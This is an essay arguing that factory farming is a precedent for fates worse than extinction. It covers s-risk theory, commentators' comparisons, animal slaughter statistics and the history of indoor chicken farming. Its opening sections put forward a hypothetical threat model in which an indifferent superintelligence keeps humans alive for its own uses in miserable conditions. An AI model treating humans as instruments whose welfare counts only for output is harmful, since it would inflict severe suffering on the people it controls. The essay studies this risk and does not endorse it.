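# Factory farming as a precedent for fates worse than extinction

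## The argument and the terms it needs

Factory farming is the raising of animals at high density, mostly indoors, to produce as much as possible at the lowest cost. It spread during the twentieth century, and by 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Farmers breed these animals for what they can provide, and feed, house and kill them on whatever schedule suits that purpose.

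Some writers on artificial intelligence see a precedent here. Much of the worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, concerns extinction: the AI pursues some unrelated goal and kills everyone along the way. The farm suggests another ending. An AI might find a use for humans, keep them alive for it, and give them lives so bad that extinction would have been the better outcome for them. In steps:

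1. A powerful agent finds weaker sentient beings useful, so it keeps them alive and breeds more of them.
2. It shapes their lives for output: where they live, what they eat, how their bodies grow, when they die.
3. It attends to their welfare only where welfare affects output.
4. The most productive life need not be a good one, so their lives can become worse than nonexistence.
5. A superintelligence could stand to humans as humans stand to chickens.
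6. So humans who survived under a superintelligence could fare worse than if it had wiped them out.

The first four steps describe farming, so evidence from farms can confirm or refute them. The fifth is an analogy, which that evidence cannot establish by itself. The conclusion is only that such a fate could happen. One real case is enough to show that something is possible, but far too little to estimate how probable it is.

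Several terms in the list need definitions. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. A hen is sentient on most views, and a tractor is not. Welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal, including its health and its feelings. Instrumental preservation means keeping beings alive only because they serve the keeper's ends, as when a farmer keeps a dairy cow only while she is profitable. A farmer who goes on feeding an old cow for years after her milk has dried up has some other motive, perhaps affection.

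We can distinguish indifference from cruelty by the weight an agent gives to welfare. Suppose an agent tries to maximize output plus *w* times the welfare of the beings it uses. If *w* is above zero, the agent is kind to some degree. If *w* is below zero, it is cruel and will give up output to make them suffer. If *w* is zero, it is indifferent. An indifferent optimizer is an indifferent agent that pursues its goal hard. It will install fans in a hen house if overheated hens lay fewer eggs, but not otherwise.

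### Fates worse than extinction, and s-risks

The idea that survival could be worse than extinction builds on a common belief about individuals. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) note that people commonly believe some fates are worse than death, the extreme case being long torture with no chance of rescue. They also cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and confinement to bed as worse than death. They concede that these ratings are predictions about such states, not reports from people living in them. But in some countries that allow voluntary euthanasia, some people do choose it over living on. Sotala and Gloor argue by analogy that a civilization's survival could be worse than its extinction if most of its people suffered enormously for most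 of their lives.

Extinction kills the people alive at the time and prevents anyone from being born afterwards, so the analogy involves two comparisons. A terrible life has to be compared with death for people already alive, and with never existing for their descendants. Chickens are mainly relevant to the second comparison, because farmers breed them for cages rather than taking them from a free life. Captive humans would be in the same position after a generation or two.

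To judge when an outcome is worse than nobody existing, Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately simple score: +1 for a predominantly happy life, 0 for never existing and −1 for a predominantly unhappy life. If four people are happy and six are unhappy, the total is 4 − 6 = −2, which is worse than the 0 of an empty world. Whether a world scores above or below an empty one depends only on which group is larger. A life of constant agony gets the same −1 as a life slightly more bad than good, which is hard to believe. If agony scored −10, one such life would cancel ten happy ones, and a much smaller unhappy group would be enough to make extinction preferable.

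Sotala and Gloor then distinguish three types of outcome:

- In a *net suffering outcome*, more people at some point in time have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness.
- A *pan-generational net suffering outcome* has the same imbalance across all the people who will ever live, so that later happiness never makes up for the misery.
- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers hellishly at some point in time, and the population is so large that this suffering overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.

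Moral theories treat temporary and pan-generational net suffering differently. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and suffering and gives them equal weight, might accept a period of net suffering if it made many more happy lives possible later. But they would always want to avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome, because the suffering across all generations would outweigh the happiness.

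Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk whose bad outcome "would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. A fate worse than extinction is survival in conditions so bad that nonexistence would have been better for those who survive, however many they are. If an AI kept a million humans in misery and no others remained, those humans would have met a fate worse than extinction, and their situation would be a net suffering outcome. It would be far below the scale of an s-risk, because far more than a million people have suffered already. Conversely, Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, imagines a universe with one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. The suffering there is astronomical, yet that universe rates above an empty one on the +1 and −1 score.

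Factory farming is also too small to qualify as an s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide says the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all suffering on Earth to date, but an s-risk would have to vastly exceed that total. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, explicitly says that animal agriculture is not an s-risk that has already happened, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Baumann uses animal agriculture as an example of how suffering can grow without anyone wanting it.

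### Who has drawn the comparison

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Hunger, disease and predation among wild animals would be an example if such life were common on many planets. Agential s-risks come from someone who wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat in war. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way to get something else causes suffering as a by-product. Baumann's economic example of this class is factory farming, where the cheapest way to meet demand for animal products happens to involve miserable conditions. The class also includes entertainment with sentient characters and experiments on sentient minds to gain information.

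Baumann's incidental class includes both agents who are indifferent to the suffering and agents who would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices required. Many people who buy cheap eggs fit the second description. In the notation above, their *w* is slightly above zero, so farming is not a pure case of indifference. Baumann also warns that an example that comes easily to mind tends to seem more representative than it is. This warning is about detailed scenarios of the future, but it applies equally to a vivid case from the past.

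Max Daniel, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, used factory farming to answer the objection that a universe filled with suffering is too specific an outcome to be likely unless someone aims at it, which hardly anyone would. Daniel agreed that few agents would aim at suffering, but argued that it can come about without anyone aiming at it. Most wars cause severe suffering without evil intent, and so does factory farming. This reply seems right, and one example is enough to support it.

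In his talk to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), Daniel also made a stronger claim, that the life of a chicken in a battery cage, a small wire cage that holds several laying hens, is so bad that it is better not to bring the chicken into existence. He presented this as something his audience already believed and gave no evidence, so it needs checking. He described s-risks as "roughly as severe as factory farming, but with an even larger scope", where severity means how bad the outcome is for one affected individual. His examples were mostly digital minds, which are possible minds that run on a computer, such as simulations that an AI might run to learn about making paperclips, or worker programs that it steers by something like pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering likewise finds the outlook for artificial minds "strikingly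 similar" to factory farming. Step 5 of the argument, which puts humans in the chickens' position, does not come from Daniel's talk.

The best-known version of the argument comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, he advises anyone who wants to know how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people to start with how humans treat their less intelligent animal cousins. He grants that the analogy is imperfect but calls it the best one "we can actually observe rather than just imagine". Sivers's notes on Harari's book *Homo Deus* also describe relations between humans and animals as "the best model we have". In another passage of the book, quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Talk to the Animals* (2017), Harari suggests that public concern for so-called lower life forms has grown "perhaps because we are about to become one".

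This comparison is broader than the numbered argument. It covers lapdogs and nature reserves as well as hen houses, and Harari's stronger party is sometimes a computer program and sometimes an upgraded human. A hostile review, Spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016), attributed Harari's expectation to his being "an evangelical vegan" and complained that he projects a transformed humanity without explaining why the change would come about. The second criticism is stronger, because how humans treat animals is not by itself a reason to expect the same from a different kind of agent. The comparison also needs an explanation of why a powerful agent would behave that way, which steps 1 to 4 attempt to give.

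In the talk transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), Harari also argued that twentieth-century states, including brutal dictatorships, built schools, hospitals and sewers because they needed millions of fit soldiers and workers. Once machines take over that work, he said, elites lose the incentive and the masses become a "useless class". In this history, people were protected by being useful and are in danger when they stop being so, whereas farm animals are confined because they are useful. The two cases are consistent, because a conscript has to be healthy and literate to be useful while a hen only has to lay eggs, but they show that step 4 depends on the kind of use.

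The bluntest wording comes from Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, who warned on a *New York Times* podcast of a "factory farming of humans", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Harvard Professor Warns That AI Execs Are Pushing World Toward Factory Farming*. She was describing what she calls the artificial state, in which machines owned by corporations make the decisions of government without the consent of the people. In her version, then, companies and the people who run them would be the ones farming humans. She made the same point in an interview, Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, where she discussed an idea from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In Chiang's view, the modern corporation already pursues its goals ruthlessly, and there is "no particular reason" to expect the same of actual robots, except that the people who run such corporations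 are having them programmed. That is a large exception, because corporations are building the most capable AI.

Lepore's other statements move away from the comparison with farming. In Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that totalitarianism and automation both make humans superfluous, and there would be no reason to farm superfluous humans. Her February 2026 lectures at Yale addressed the fear itself. The abstract, Tanner Lectures' *Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Yale University* (2026), describes the fear that robots will drive humans extinct or reduce them to the status of animals as a form of dread and grief at what humanity has done to nature, and especially at "its ravaging of animals". This may well explain where the fear comes from, but the danger could still be real.

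Animal advocates now use the comparison too, sometimes with a different mechanism in mind. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI is learning from how humans treat other animals and could one day apply the same logic to humans. Better examples might correct this kind of imitation, but an indifferent optimizer would not need an example. It would confine humans because it had calculated that confinement used the fewest resources.

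The strength of the precedent therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether sentient beings tend to have lives worse than nonexistence when their keeper cares only about output, or whether most such cases are milder than the caged hen's. The second is whether humans would be useful to a superintelligence. If a machine could do whatever the AI would use humans for, the AI would have no reason to keep them, and the argument would fail at step 1.

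## How many animals are farmed and killed each year

In 2024 people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food, 1.85% more than the year before. About nine in ten were chickens. The total comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which adds up figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). The FAO gathers farm statistics from governments, and its slaughter data for 1961 to 2024 are available in Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* data explorer. For most species the table below uses the 2021 numbers in Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023).

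People kill more aquatic animals than land animals for food. The website Fishcount estimates that farms killed 86 to 181 billion fish in 2022, and 310 to 950 billion crustaceans such as shrimp. Sentient Media, a news outlet that covers animal farming, estimates that people catch 3 to 6 billion wild fish a day, or roughly 1.1 to 2.2 trillion a year. Wild fish are probably the largest group that people kill for food, but they add little to the precedent because nobody breeds, feeds or houses them, so catching them is not instrumental preservation.

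Insects are the least well recorded farmed animals. The FAO's list of livestock products has entries for silkworm cocoons and honey but none for insects raised as food or animal feed. Animal Ethics' *The exploitation of invertebrates in numbers* estimates that silk production kills five to twelve times as many animals a year as the trade in mammals and birds for food. At 80 billion mammals and birds a year, that would be 400 to 960 billion silkworms. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, reports that investors are putting billions of dollars into farming other insects. If those farms grow, the missing entry will matter more.

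Most estimates of how many animals are alive at one time are older. The World Economic Forum (2019) gives numbers for the main land species, and *Global farmed & factory farmed animals estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) gives a total for land animals. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives a range for farmed fish based on 2015 data. The shrimp figure is Waldhorn and Autric's estimate, as cited by Rethink Priorities.

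| Animals | Killed in a year | Alive at one time | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land animals | 87.9 billion (2024) | 31 billion | Faunalytics; Anthis and Anthis |
| Chickens | 73.8 billion (2021) | 19 billion | Our World in Data; World Economic Forum |
| Ducks | 4.2 billion (2024) | no figure | Faunalytics |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion (2021) | 1 billion | Our World in Data; World Economic Forum |
| Geese and turkeys | 1.3 billion (2022) | no figure | Faunalytics |
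| Sheep | 617 million (2021) | 1 billion | Our World in Data; World Economic Forum |
| Goats | 501 million (2021) | no figure | Our World in Data |
| Cattle | 332 million (2021) | 1.5 billion | Our World in Data; World Economic Forum |
| Farmed fish | 86–181 billion (2022) | 73–180 billion (2015) | Fishcount; Fishcount |
| Wild-caught fish | 1.1–2.2 trillion | not kept | Sentient Media |
| Farmed crustaceans | 310–950 billion (2022) | 230 billion (shrimp only) | Fishcount; *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* |
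| Silkworms | roughly 400–960 billion | no figure | Animal Ethics |
| Insects for food and feed | no FAO count | no FAO count | |

### Killed in a year and alive at one time

People kill almost four times as many chickens in a year as are alive on any one day. With cattle it is the other way round, and more than four are alive for each one killed. The reason is how long the animals live. If a population stays about the same size, then

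number alive = number killed per year × average lifespan in years.

Farmers typically slaughter broilers, or chickens raised for meat, at around six weeks old. A farmer who refilled a shed the day it emptied could therefore raise almost nine broilers a year in the space of one. With 73.8 billion slaughtered worldwide each year, about 8.5 billion are alive at a time (73.8 billion × 42/365).

Dividing the 1.5 billion cattle alive at any one time by the 332 million killed each year gives an average life of about four and a half years. Dairy cows raise this average because farmers keep them for as long as they give enough milk. Fishcount estimates that 73 to 180 billion farmed fish were alive at any one time in 2015, and its researchers estimate that 67 to 147 billion were killed that year, which suggests an average life of a little over a year.

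Someone who objects to killing will care about the yearly total. The argument from factory farming is about what it is like for animals to live on farms, so the better measure for it is the number alive there on a typical day. A short-lived species with a high yearly kill looks larger in the first column of the table than in the second.

The figures for living animals are less reliable than those for slaughter. They cover the animals present when a country takes its count, according to the FAO's definition, and they do not always fit the slaughter figures. In Indonesia, the FAO's numbers for 2017 implied that meat chickens lived for 257 days on average, although broilers there rarely live beyond 35 days. The 19 billion chickens in the table include laying hens and breeding birds, which explains part of the difference from the 8.5 billion figure. Errors like those in the Indonesian data may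 explain some of the rest.

### How a weight of fish becomes a number of fish

Governments report to the FAO how many land animals are slaughtered. The quality of the data varies because some countries count only animals that pass through inspected slaughterhouses, others add an estimate of what families kill for themselves, and many report nothing for some species. Faunalytics gives the 2024 total as 87,896,729,120. The data can't support that much precision, but nobody thinks the true number is half or double that.

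Fish are a different matter, because the FAO publishes only their weight. To get a number, someone has to divide:

number of fish = total weight ÷ average weight of one fish.

The number of fish in a reported tonnage depends on their average weight. Farmers in Thailand raise Nile tilapia, a common farmed species, to between 200 and 500 grams in ponds and to between 500 grams and a kilogram in cages. If a country reported a million tonnes (a billion kilograms) of tilapia, that would be 5 billion fish at an average of 200 grams each, but 1 billion at an average of a kilogram.

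Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, divided the tonnage of farmed fish by average weight at slaughter, for each species and country they could. They searched the internet and found 237 slaughter weights in 159 documents, from research articles to marketing websites. They ranked the weights by how trustworthy they seemed and used the best available for each species, or an average from related species where they had none. They estimated that the 56 million tonnes of fish farmed in 2019 came from 78 to 171 billion animals, which implies an average weight of about 330 to 720 grams.

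Their checks show how much the estimate depends on the choice of weights. When they used every weight they had collected, good or bad, the range widened to 66 to 269 billion. In the few cases where a government census existed, they could compare its weights with those from their other sources. The weights matched well for salmon and trout. For channel catfish in the United States, the lower weight from the other sources was half the census figure, which would have doubled the upper estimate of the number of fish. Three species are too few to show how far off the other weights might be.

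Errors in the total weight matter much less. The FAO's newest fisheries report, *The State of World Fisheries and Aquaculture 2026*, puts world production of aquatic animals in 2024 at 195 million tonnes, according to Farming News' *FAO* (2026). UN News' *Global fish production hits new high, but climate threats loom* (2026) gives the report's figure as 188.2 million. The two figures differ by less than 4%, while the range for body weight is more than twofold. The report also puts farmed production above 100 million tonnes for the first time, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). Dividing that whole weight by the weight of a fish would overcount the fish, because more than half of what farmers raise in the sea is molluscs such as mussels and oysters.

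The numbers of wild fish and crustaceans are also estimated from total weight. The average wild-caught fish weighs only about 36 to 73 grams, because so much of the catch is anchoveta and other small species, many of which are made into fishmeal and oil. The wild catch therefore contains around ten times as many fish as farms produce, though the two weigh roughly the same. The highest estimate for crustaceans is three times the lowest. Scientists are also less sure that shrimp can feel anything than that chickens can, so for the largest numbers in the table, both the count and the animals' capacity to feel are uncertain.

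### The share in factory farms

Not all of these animals live on factory farms, and nobody has counted how many do. The most quoted estimate comes from Anthis and Anthis of the Sentience Institute, a research organization that studies social change. They estimate that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live on factory farms, or over 90% of all farmed animals. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* repeats the 74% figure, with a warning that it is uncertain, and calculates that around 23 billion land animals are on factory farms at any given time.

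The method works best for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency legally defines a concentrated animal feeding operation as a farm that holds many animals in intensive conditions for more than 45 days. Using that definition and government data, the Sentience Institute estimated that 99% of American livestock are factory-farmed, according to Voronoi's *Almost all livestock in the United States is factory-farmed*. The share is above 98% for chickens and pigs, and about three-quarters for cows.

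Most countries have no such category or data. For the world figure, Anthis and Anthis relied heavily on numbers from the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, whose methodology they acknowledge is unclear. The 74% is therefore best read as "probably most", and the true share could plausibly be ten points higher or lower.

The figure of over 90% also depends on counting every fish farm as a factory farm, which is another weakness. Anthis and Anthis estimate that 38.8 to 215.9 billion farmed fish are alive at one time, against 31 billion land animals. If all the fish are counted as factory-farmed, the overall share is between 88% and 97%. If none are, it is between 9% and 33%. Neither extreme is right, since a village carp pond and a salmon cage at sea have little in common, but the range shows that the overall share depends mostly on how many fish are counted as factory-farmed.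 The figure of 23 billion factory-farmed land animals is safer to use, and it is almost three times the number of people alive.

Factory-farmed animals probably make up a larger share of animals killed each year than of animals alive at any one time. Broiler chickens are killed after weeks in intensive sheds, while many cattle and sheep spend years on pasture, so a yearly count of deaths gives more weight to factory-farmed animals. Our World in Data therefore expects more than three-quarters of the chickens slaughtered each year to come from factory farms.

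### Growth since 1961, and the move to smaller animals

In 1961, people slaughtered around two chickens for every person on Earth, and they now slaughter nine a year (Our World in Data, 2025). The human population also grew from about three billion to more than eight billion, so the yearly total rose about twelvefold, from around 6 billion chickens to over 70 billion.

Chicken farming has grown faster than the farming of other animals. The average person now eats about six times as much chicken as two generations ago but only twice as much pork, according to *From pork to poultry*, an article on FAO data. Faunalytics' *Worldwide Animal Slaughter Statistics* lists 47 billion chickens and 291 million cattle slaughtered in 2004. By 2021 the number of chickens had grown by 57% and the number of cattle by 14%. As chicken became cheap, it made up a growing share of the meat people ate.

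This shift raises the number of animals killed for each tonne of meat. More than 70 billion chickens yield around 120 million tonnes of meat a year, according to Compassion in Food Business' *Global Broiler Chicken Production* (2023), which works out to about 1.7 kilograms per bird, or 580 birds per tonne. If one beef animal yields 250 kilograms, a tonne of beef takes four animals. Replacing beef with the same weight of chicken therefore causes about 145 times as many deaths.

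The difference in time spent on farms is much smaller. At six weeks each, 580 broilers live for a total of about 67 years, compared with 18 years for four cattle at four and a half years each. A tonne of chicken therefore involves nearly four times as much animal time on farms as a tonne of beef. This difference matters to the precedent mainly if a week in a broiler shed is at least as bad as a week of a cow's life.

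The number of farmed fish killed each year has grown even faster. Mood and colleagues estimate that it rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019, from 13 billion to 124 billion (the midpoints of their estimates), and overtook the number of birds and mammals combined in 2006. The total weight rose only 6.5-fold because small species made up a growing share. The most numerous of these is the pond loach, farmed mainly in China, with 14 to 36 billion killed in 2019. Some of the apparent shift toward small species may come from a change in reporting, since the FAO's statistics did not list Chinese pond loach separately before 2003.

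### What the totals leave out

The FAO counts animals slaughtered for meat, so its total leaves out animals that die on farms in other ways. The largest known group left out is male chicks of egg-laying breeds. They don't lay eggs and grow too little meat to be worth feeding, so hatcheries kill about six billion of them a year, according to Sentient Media's *How many chickens are killed*. Including them would raise the total for land animals by about 7%.

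The slaughter counts also exclude animals that die from disease or accidents before slaughter. If even 5% of broilers died in the shed, that would add almost four billion deaths a year. The farmed fish estimates may miss a larger share, because they are calculated from the weight of fish sold and exclude those that died while growing. The FAO's livestock counts exclude animals in fur farms, and the wild-catch figures omit fish that crews throw back dead or land illegally.

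## The first indoor chicken farms and what made them possible

A century ago almost no chickens spent their whole lives indoors. Until the First World War, nearly every American farmer kept a few hens for eggs and ate them when they stopped laying, as the journalist Maryn McKenna describes in an excerpt from her book *Big Chicken*. The birds scratched around the barnyard for grain and grubs. Farmers had good reasons not to shut large flocks in sheds, since chickens went lame without sunlight and caught diseases from one another when crowded. Yet by 1960 American farms were producing nearly two billion meat chickens a year, mostly indoors.

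Histories of indoor chicken farming usually start with a flock in Ocean View, Delaware. According to the University of Delaware, Cecile Steele ordered 50 chicks for egg production in 1923, but the hatchery sent 500, so she raised them for meat. The National Register of Historic Places' *First Broiler House* describes the kind of building she used, a wooden house 16 feet square with a coal stove, where the farmer fed and watered the birds by hand. Each chick had about half a square foot. Of the 500, 387 survived to about two pounds, and Steele sold them for 62 cents a pound, more than $11 in today's money. That price made a larger flock worthwhile even though almost a quarter of the birds had died. Steele started 1,000 chicks the next year and had room for about 10,000 by the third.

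Neighbors who were losing their income from eggs, strawberries and seafood copied her, and the Delmarva Peninsula, between the Chesapeake and Delaware bays, became the first center of the broiler industry. Some of the story may be legend. *The 500* (2016), a local history piece by Broadkill Blogger, notes that no newspaper from the time corroborates parts of it.

### Sunlight

Chickens make vitamin D when ultraviolet light reaches their skin, and they need it to build bone. Chicks that grew up indoors developed "leg weakness", a form of rickets. Farmers could therefore confine chickens only for fairly short periods, according to *Making Meat* (Boyd 2001), a history of science in the American chicken industry. In the early 1920s researchers at the University of Wisconsin found that vitamin D in the diet prevented the condition. Farmers began adding cod-liver oil, which is rich in the vitamin,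 to the feed. Hens could then stay inside all year, and chicks could grow to full size indoors.

In 1928 D. C. Kennard of the Ohio Agricultural Experiment Station wrote that nobody could raise chicks in large numbers without confining them, because farmers could control temperature, ventilation and sanitation only indoors. Thirty years later L. C. Norris, a leading poultry nutritionist, said that the industry would not have developed without vitamin D.

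Cod-liver oil presumably spared chicks some suffering by preventing lameness, but it also removed the main practical reason for letting them out. When farmers had to let chickens out for ultraviolet light, the birds also got space, fresh air and things to peck at. Once the oil replaced the light, farmers no longer had to provide these.

### Disease

Pullorum, a salmonella infection that hens pass to their chicks, killed as much as half of the Delmarva flock during the 1920s and 1930s, according to Boyd. Hatcheries could prevent it by finding infected hens and no longer breeding from them, but farmers who bought day-old chicks could not tell whether a hatchery had done this. In 1935 the federal government set up the National Poultry Improvement Plan, under which state agencies tested breeding flocks and inspected hatcheries. By 1975 only about eight in a million chickens tested had antibodies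 to pullorum.

Viruses spread from bird to bird, so removing infected hens did less to stop them. Around 1930 Ernest Goodpasture and Alice Woodruff found a way to grow viruses in chick embryos, which led to a commercial vaccine against fowl pox and later to many other vaccines. Marek's disease, a virus that causes cancer in chickens, became a serious threat in the 1960s, when inspectors condemned as many as a fifth of American broiler flocks. Researchers produced a vaccine in the 1970s, but new strains have since made older vaccines ineffective. Farmers routinely use drugs against coccidiosis, a disease caused by a parasite.

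By the late 1990s about 5% of American broilers died before slaughter, compared with 23% of Steele's first flock. Steele's birds took 16 weeks to grow, according to a Delaware Public Archives historical marker, while broilers in the 1990s took less than seven. The weekly death rate fell from about 1.6% to 0.8%. One flock is weak evidence about the 1920s, but Delmarva's pullorum losses suggest that Steele's losses were not unusually high.

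Boyd emphasizes that the losses also became predictable, so companies could include them in their costs. Disease still cost the American poultry industry about $1.6 billion in 1997. Much like these companies, an indifferent optimizer would pay for prevention until the next dollar spent saved less than a dollar's worth of birds, and accept the remaining deaths.

### Labor

Caring for a large flock by hand took too much work. In 1940 farmers spent an average of 250 hours of labor per 1,000 birds raised, according to Boyd. By 1955 they spent 48 hours. Power lines had reached the rural South by then, and electric heaters and automatic feeders took over much of the daily work. On egg farms, conveyor belts later collected the eggs.

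Hatching had already moved from hens to machines. The United States had 250 commercial hatcheries in 1918 and more than 10,000 in 1927, and by 1934 about half the country's chickens came from artificial incubators. A newly hatched chick can live for up to 72 hours without food or water, so hatcheries could send chicks by mail.

The 1955 figure works out to less than three minutes of human labor over each chicken's whole life. In that time, a farmer can notice that a flock is doing badly, but will often miss one lame or sick chicken. Treating birds individually would also have cost more than most of them were worth. Medicines that farmers could mix into the feed or water for a whole shed suited this system much better.

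### The antibiotic experiment

During the Second World War, American chicken production almost tripled. Afterwards the market collapsed, and farmers cut costs by replacing the fishmeal in chicken feed with cheaper soybeans. Chickens grew slowly on soybeans, so drug companies looked for a supplement that would speed up their growth. Merck found one in vitamin B12, a by-product of making the antibiotic streptomycin.

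At a rival company, Lederle Laboratories, Thomas Jukes wondered whether the leftovers from making its own antibiotic, Aureomycin, would work too. According to McKenna, Jukes fed hens and roosters a diet low in nutrients so that their chicks would be weak and the effect of any supplement would be easier to see. He divided the chicks into groups of 12. One group got only the poor diet, and the others also got various supplements, including the mash in which Lederle had brewed Aureomycin. He weighed the chicks on Christmas Day 1948, when they were 25 days old. Most of those on the poor diet alone had died. Those that got the most Aureomycin mash weighed almost ten ounces, a third more than the chicks on Merck's B12. In 1950, Jukes and his colleague Robert Stokstad announced that the antibiotic was speeding growth.

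The groups were small and the chicks malnourished, and the mash contained other substances besides the drug. Whitehill, Oleson and Hutchings (1950), also at Lederle, resolved the last two problems in *Stimulatory Effect of Aureomycin on the Growth of Chicks* by using purified Aureomycin and normal chicks from a commercial hatchery. On one laboratory diet, three-week-old chicks averaged 223 grams without the drug and 263 grams with 50 milligrams of it per kilogram of feed, an 18% increase. The drug also sped growth on ordinary commercial feed. Injecting it made no significant difference, which fitted the idea that it acted on gut bacteria. Half a century later, scientists were still debating exactly how it worked.

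Farmers wanted Aureomycin before anyone had studied it for long. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and five other antibiotics for animal feed in 1951, without a public hearing. In 1953 the FDA also allowed farmers to use Aureomycin to prevent disease, at up to 200 grams per ton of feed instead of 10. McKenna argues that the second approval mattered more for how animals lived, because farmers could crowd them more tightly and clean the barns less often without causing outbreaks.

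According to Boyd, American livestock ate about 490,000 pounds of antibiotics in 1954 and 1.2 million in 1960. By the 1970s, all commercial poultry in the country got antibacterial drugs in their feed. In 1979, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, described "crowded, stressful environments, made possible in part by the routine use of antibacterials".

### How much confinement depends on antibiotics

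If crowding were possible only because of growth promoters, a ban on them should have forced farmers to give chickens more room. Estimates from the 1970s suggested that banning antibiotics in feed would cut production by 8 to 20%, but later evidence points to a much smaller effect. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University analyzed data from the chicken company Perdue on seven million birds. They found that the drugs helped the birds grow but cost about a penny more per chicken than the extra meat was worth, Poultry World reported. The National Chicken Council, a trade group, called the study flawed because it used average costs. *Reducing Antibiotic Dependence in Poultry*, a 2026 review, notes that the benefit may be shrinking. This would make sense if the drugs work mainly by suppressing mild infections, because cleaner sheds and better vaccines would leave fewer infections to suppress.

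Governments have also tested the question in practice. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006, and European farmers went on keeping broilers indoors. In the United States, limits that took effect in January 2017 ended the use of medically important antibiotics, meaning those that doctors also rely on, to speed growth. Farm Forward's *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), an analysis by a group that campaigns against factory farming, uses government data to show what happened to sales:

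| Animal | Change in sales per kilogram of animal, 2016–2024 | Milligrams sold per pound of meat, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | −55% | 6 |
| Cattle | −17% | 108 |
| Pigs | −13% | 109 |
| Turkeys | +14% | 146 |

American chicken companies therefore cut these drugs by more than half without giving up indoor farming. This is good evidence that confinement no longer depends on them, at least for chickens, but it doesn't show that confinement could continue without drugs. The table leaves out antibiotics used only in animals, and medically important ones made up 56% of the antibiotics sold for American livestock in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024). Farmers may also still give antibiotics to healthy animals to prevent disease. The environmental law group Earthjustice says in a 2026 petition that most antibiotics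 sold in the United States go to whole herds or flocks for this purpose, often for long periods.

Total use is not falling everywhere. The FDA reports that American sales of medically important antibiotics for livestock rose 16% in 2024, from 6.1 million kilograms in 2023, but were still 27% below their 2015 peak. British sales of antibiotics for animals are 56% below their 2014 level, according to FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026). Worldwide, use in animals fell by 4% between 2022 and 2024, and 19% of the World Organisation for Animal Health's member countries still use antimicrobials to promote growth, according to Vet Candy, a veterinary news site.

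Indoor farming therefore needs some way of controlling disease, though no single drug seems to be essential. Before farmers had a way to do this, a farmer who crowded chickens into a dark shed ended up with lame, sick and dead birds and had little to sell. Self-interest partly limited how bad conditions could get, even when the farmer cared nothing about chickens. Vitamin D, vaccines and drugs weakened that limit by keeping birds alive and growing in conditions that would earlier have killed many of them.

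The history of indoor chicken farms weakens the objection that an AI with a use for humans would have to treat them well because sick or miserable people work badly. How well it had to treat them would depend on what else it could do to keep them productive. Farmers found substitutes for sunlight and space within a few decades, and a superintelligence would probably find more.

The same inputs also spared chickens a great deal of disease, so the history doesn't establish that the average bird was worse off in a 1960 shed than in a 1920 barnyard. The limit didn't disappear either, and a farmer who pushes a flock too hard can still lose all of it. Boyd argues that nearly every step in industrializing the chicken created new risks, such as resistant bacteria and viruses that spread quickly through large, genetically similar flocks.

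### The companies, and what people wanted

By the early 1960s large firms controlled as much as 90% of American broiler production. Boyd calls them integrators because each owned its hatcheries, feed mills and slaughterhouses and hired farmers to do the part in between. The company delivers day-old chicks, feed and medicine, and it owns the birds throughout. The farmer provides the labor, the energy and a shed built to the company's specifications. Each contract typically covers one flock, and the pay depends on how well the farmer does compared with others at turning feed into chicken:

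feed conversion = pounds of feed eaten ÷ pounds of live chicken produced.

In 1935 it took 4.4 pounds of feed to produce a pound of broiler, and by 1965 it took 2.5, partly because breeders had developed faster-growing birds. Farmers earn more when their birds need less feed per pound. Treating a disease that slows growth can therefore be profitable, but making the birds more comfortable earns the farmer nothing unless it also reduces the feed needed per pound. In the notation used earlier, the contract sets *w*, the weight given to welfare, at zero. Any fondness the farmer may have for chickens makes less difference than it would have in 1920, because the company chooses the breed, the feed and the design of the shed.

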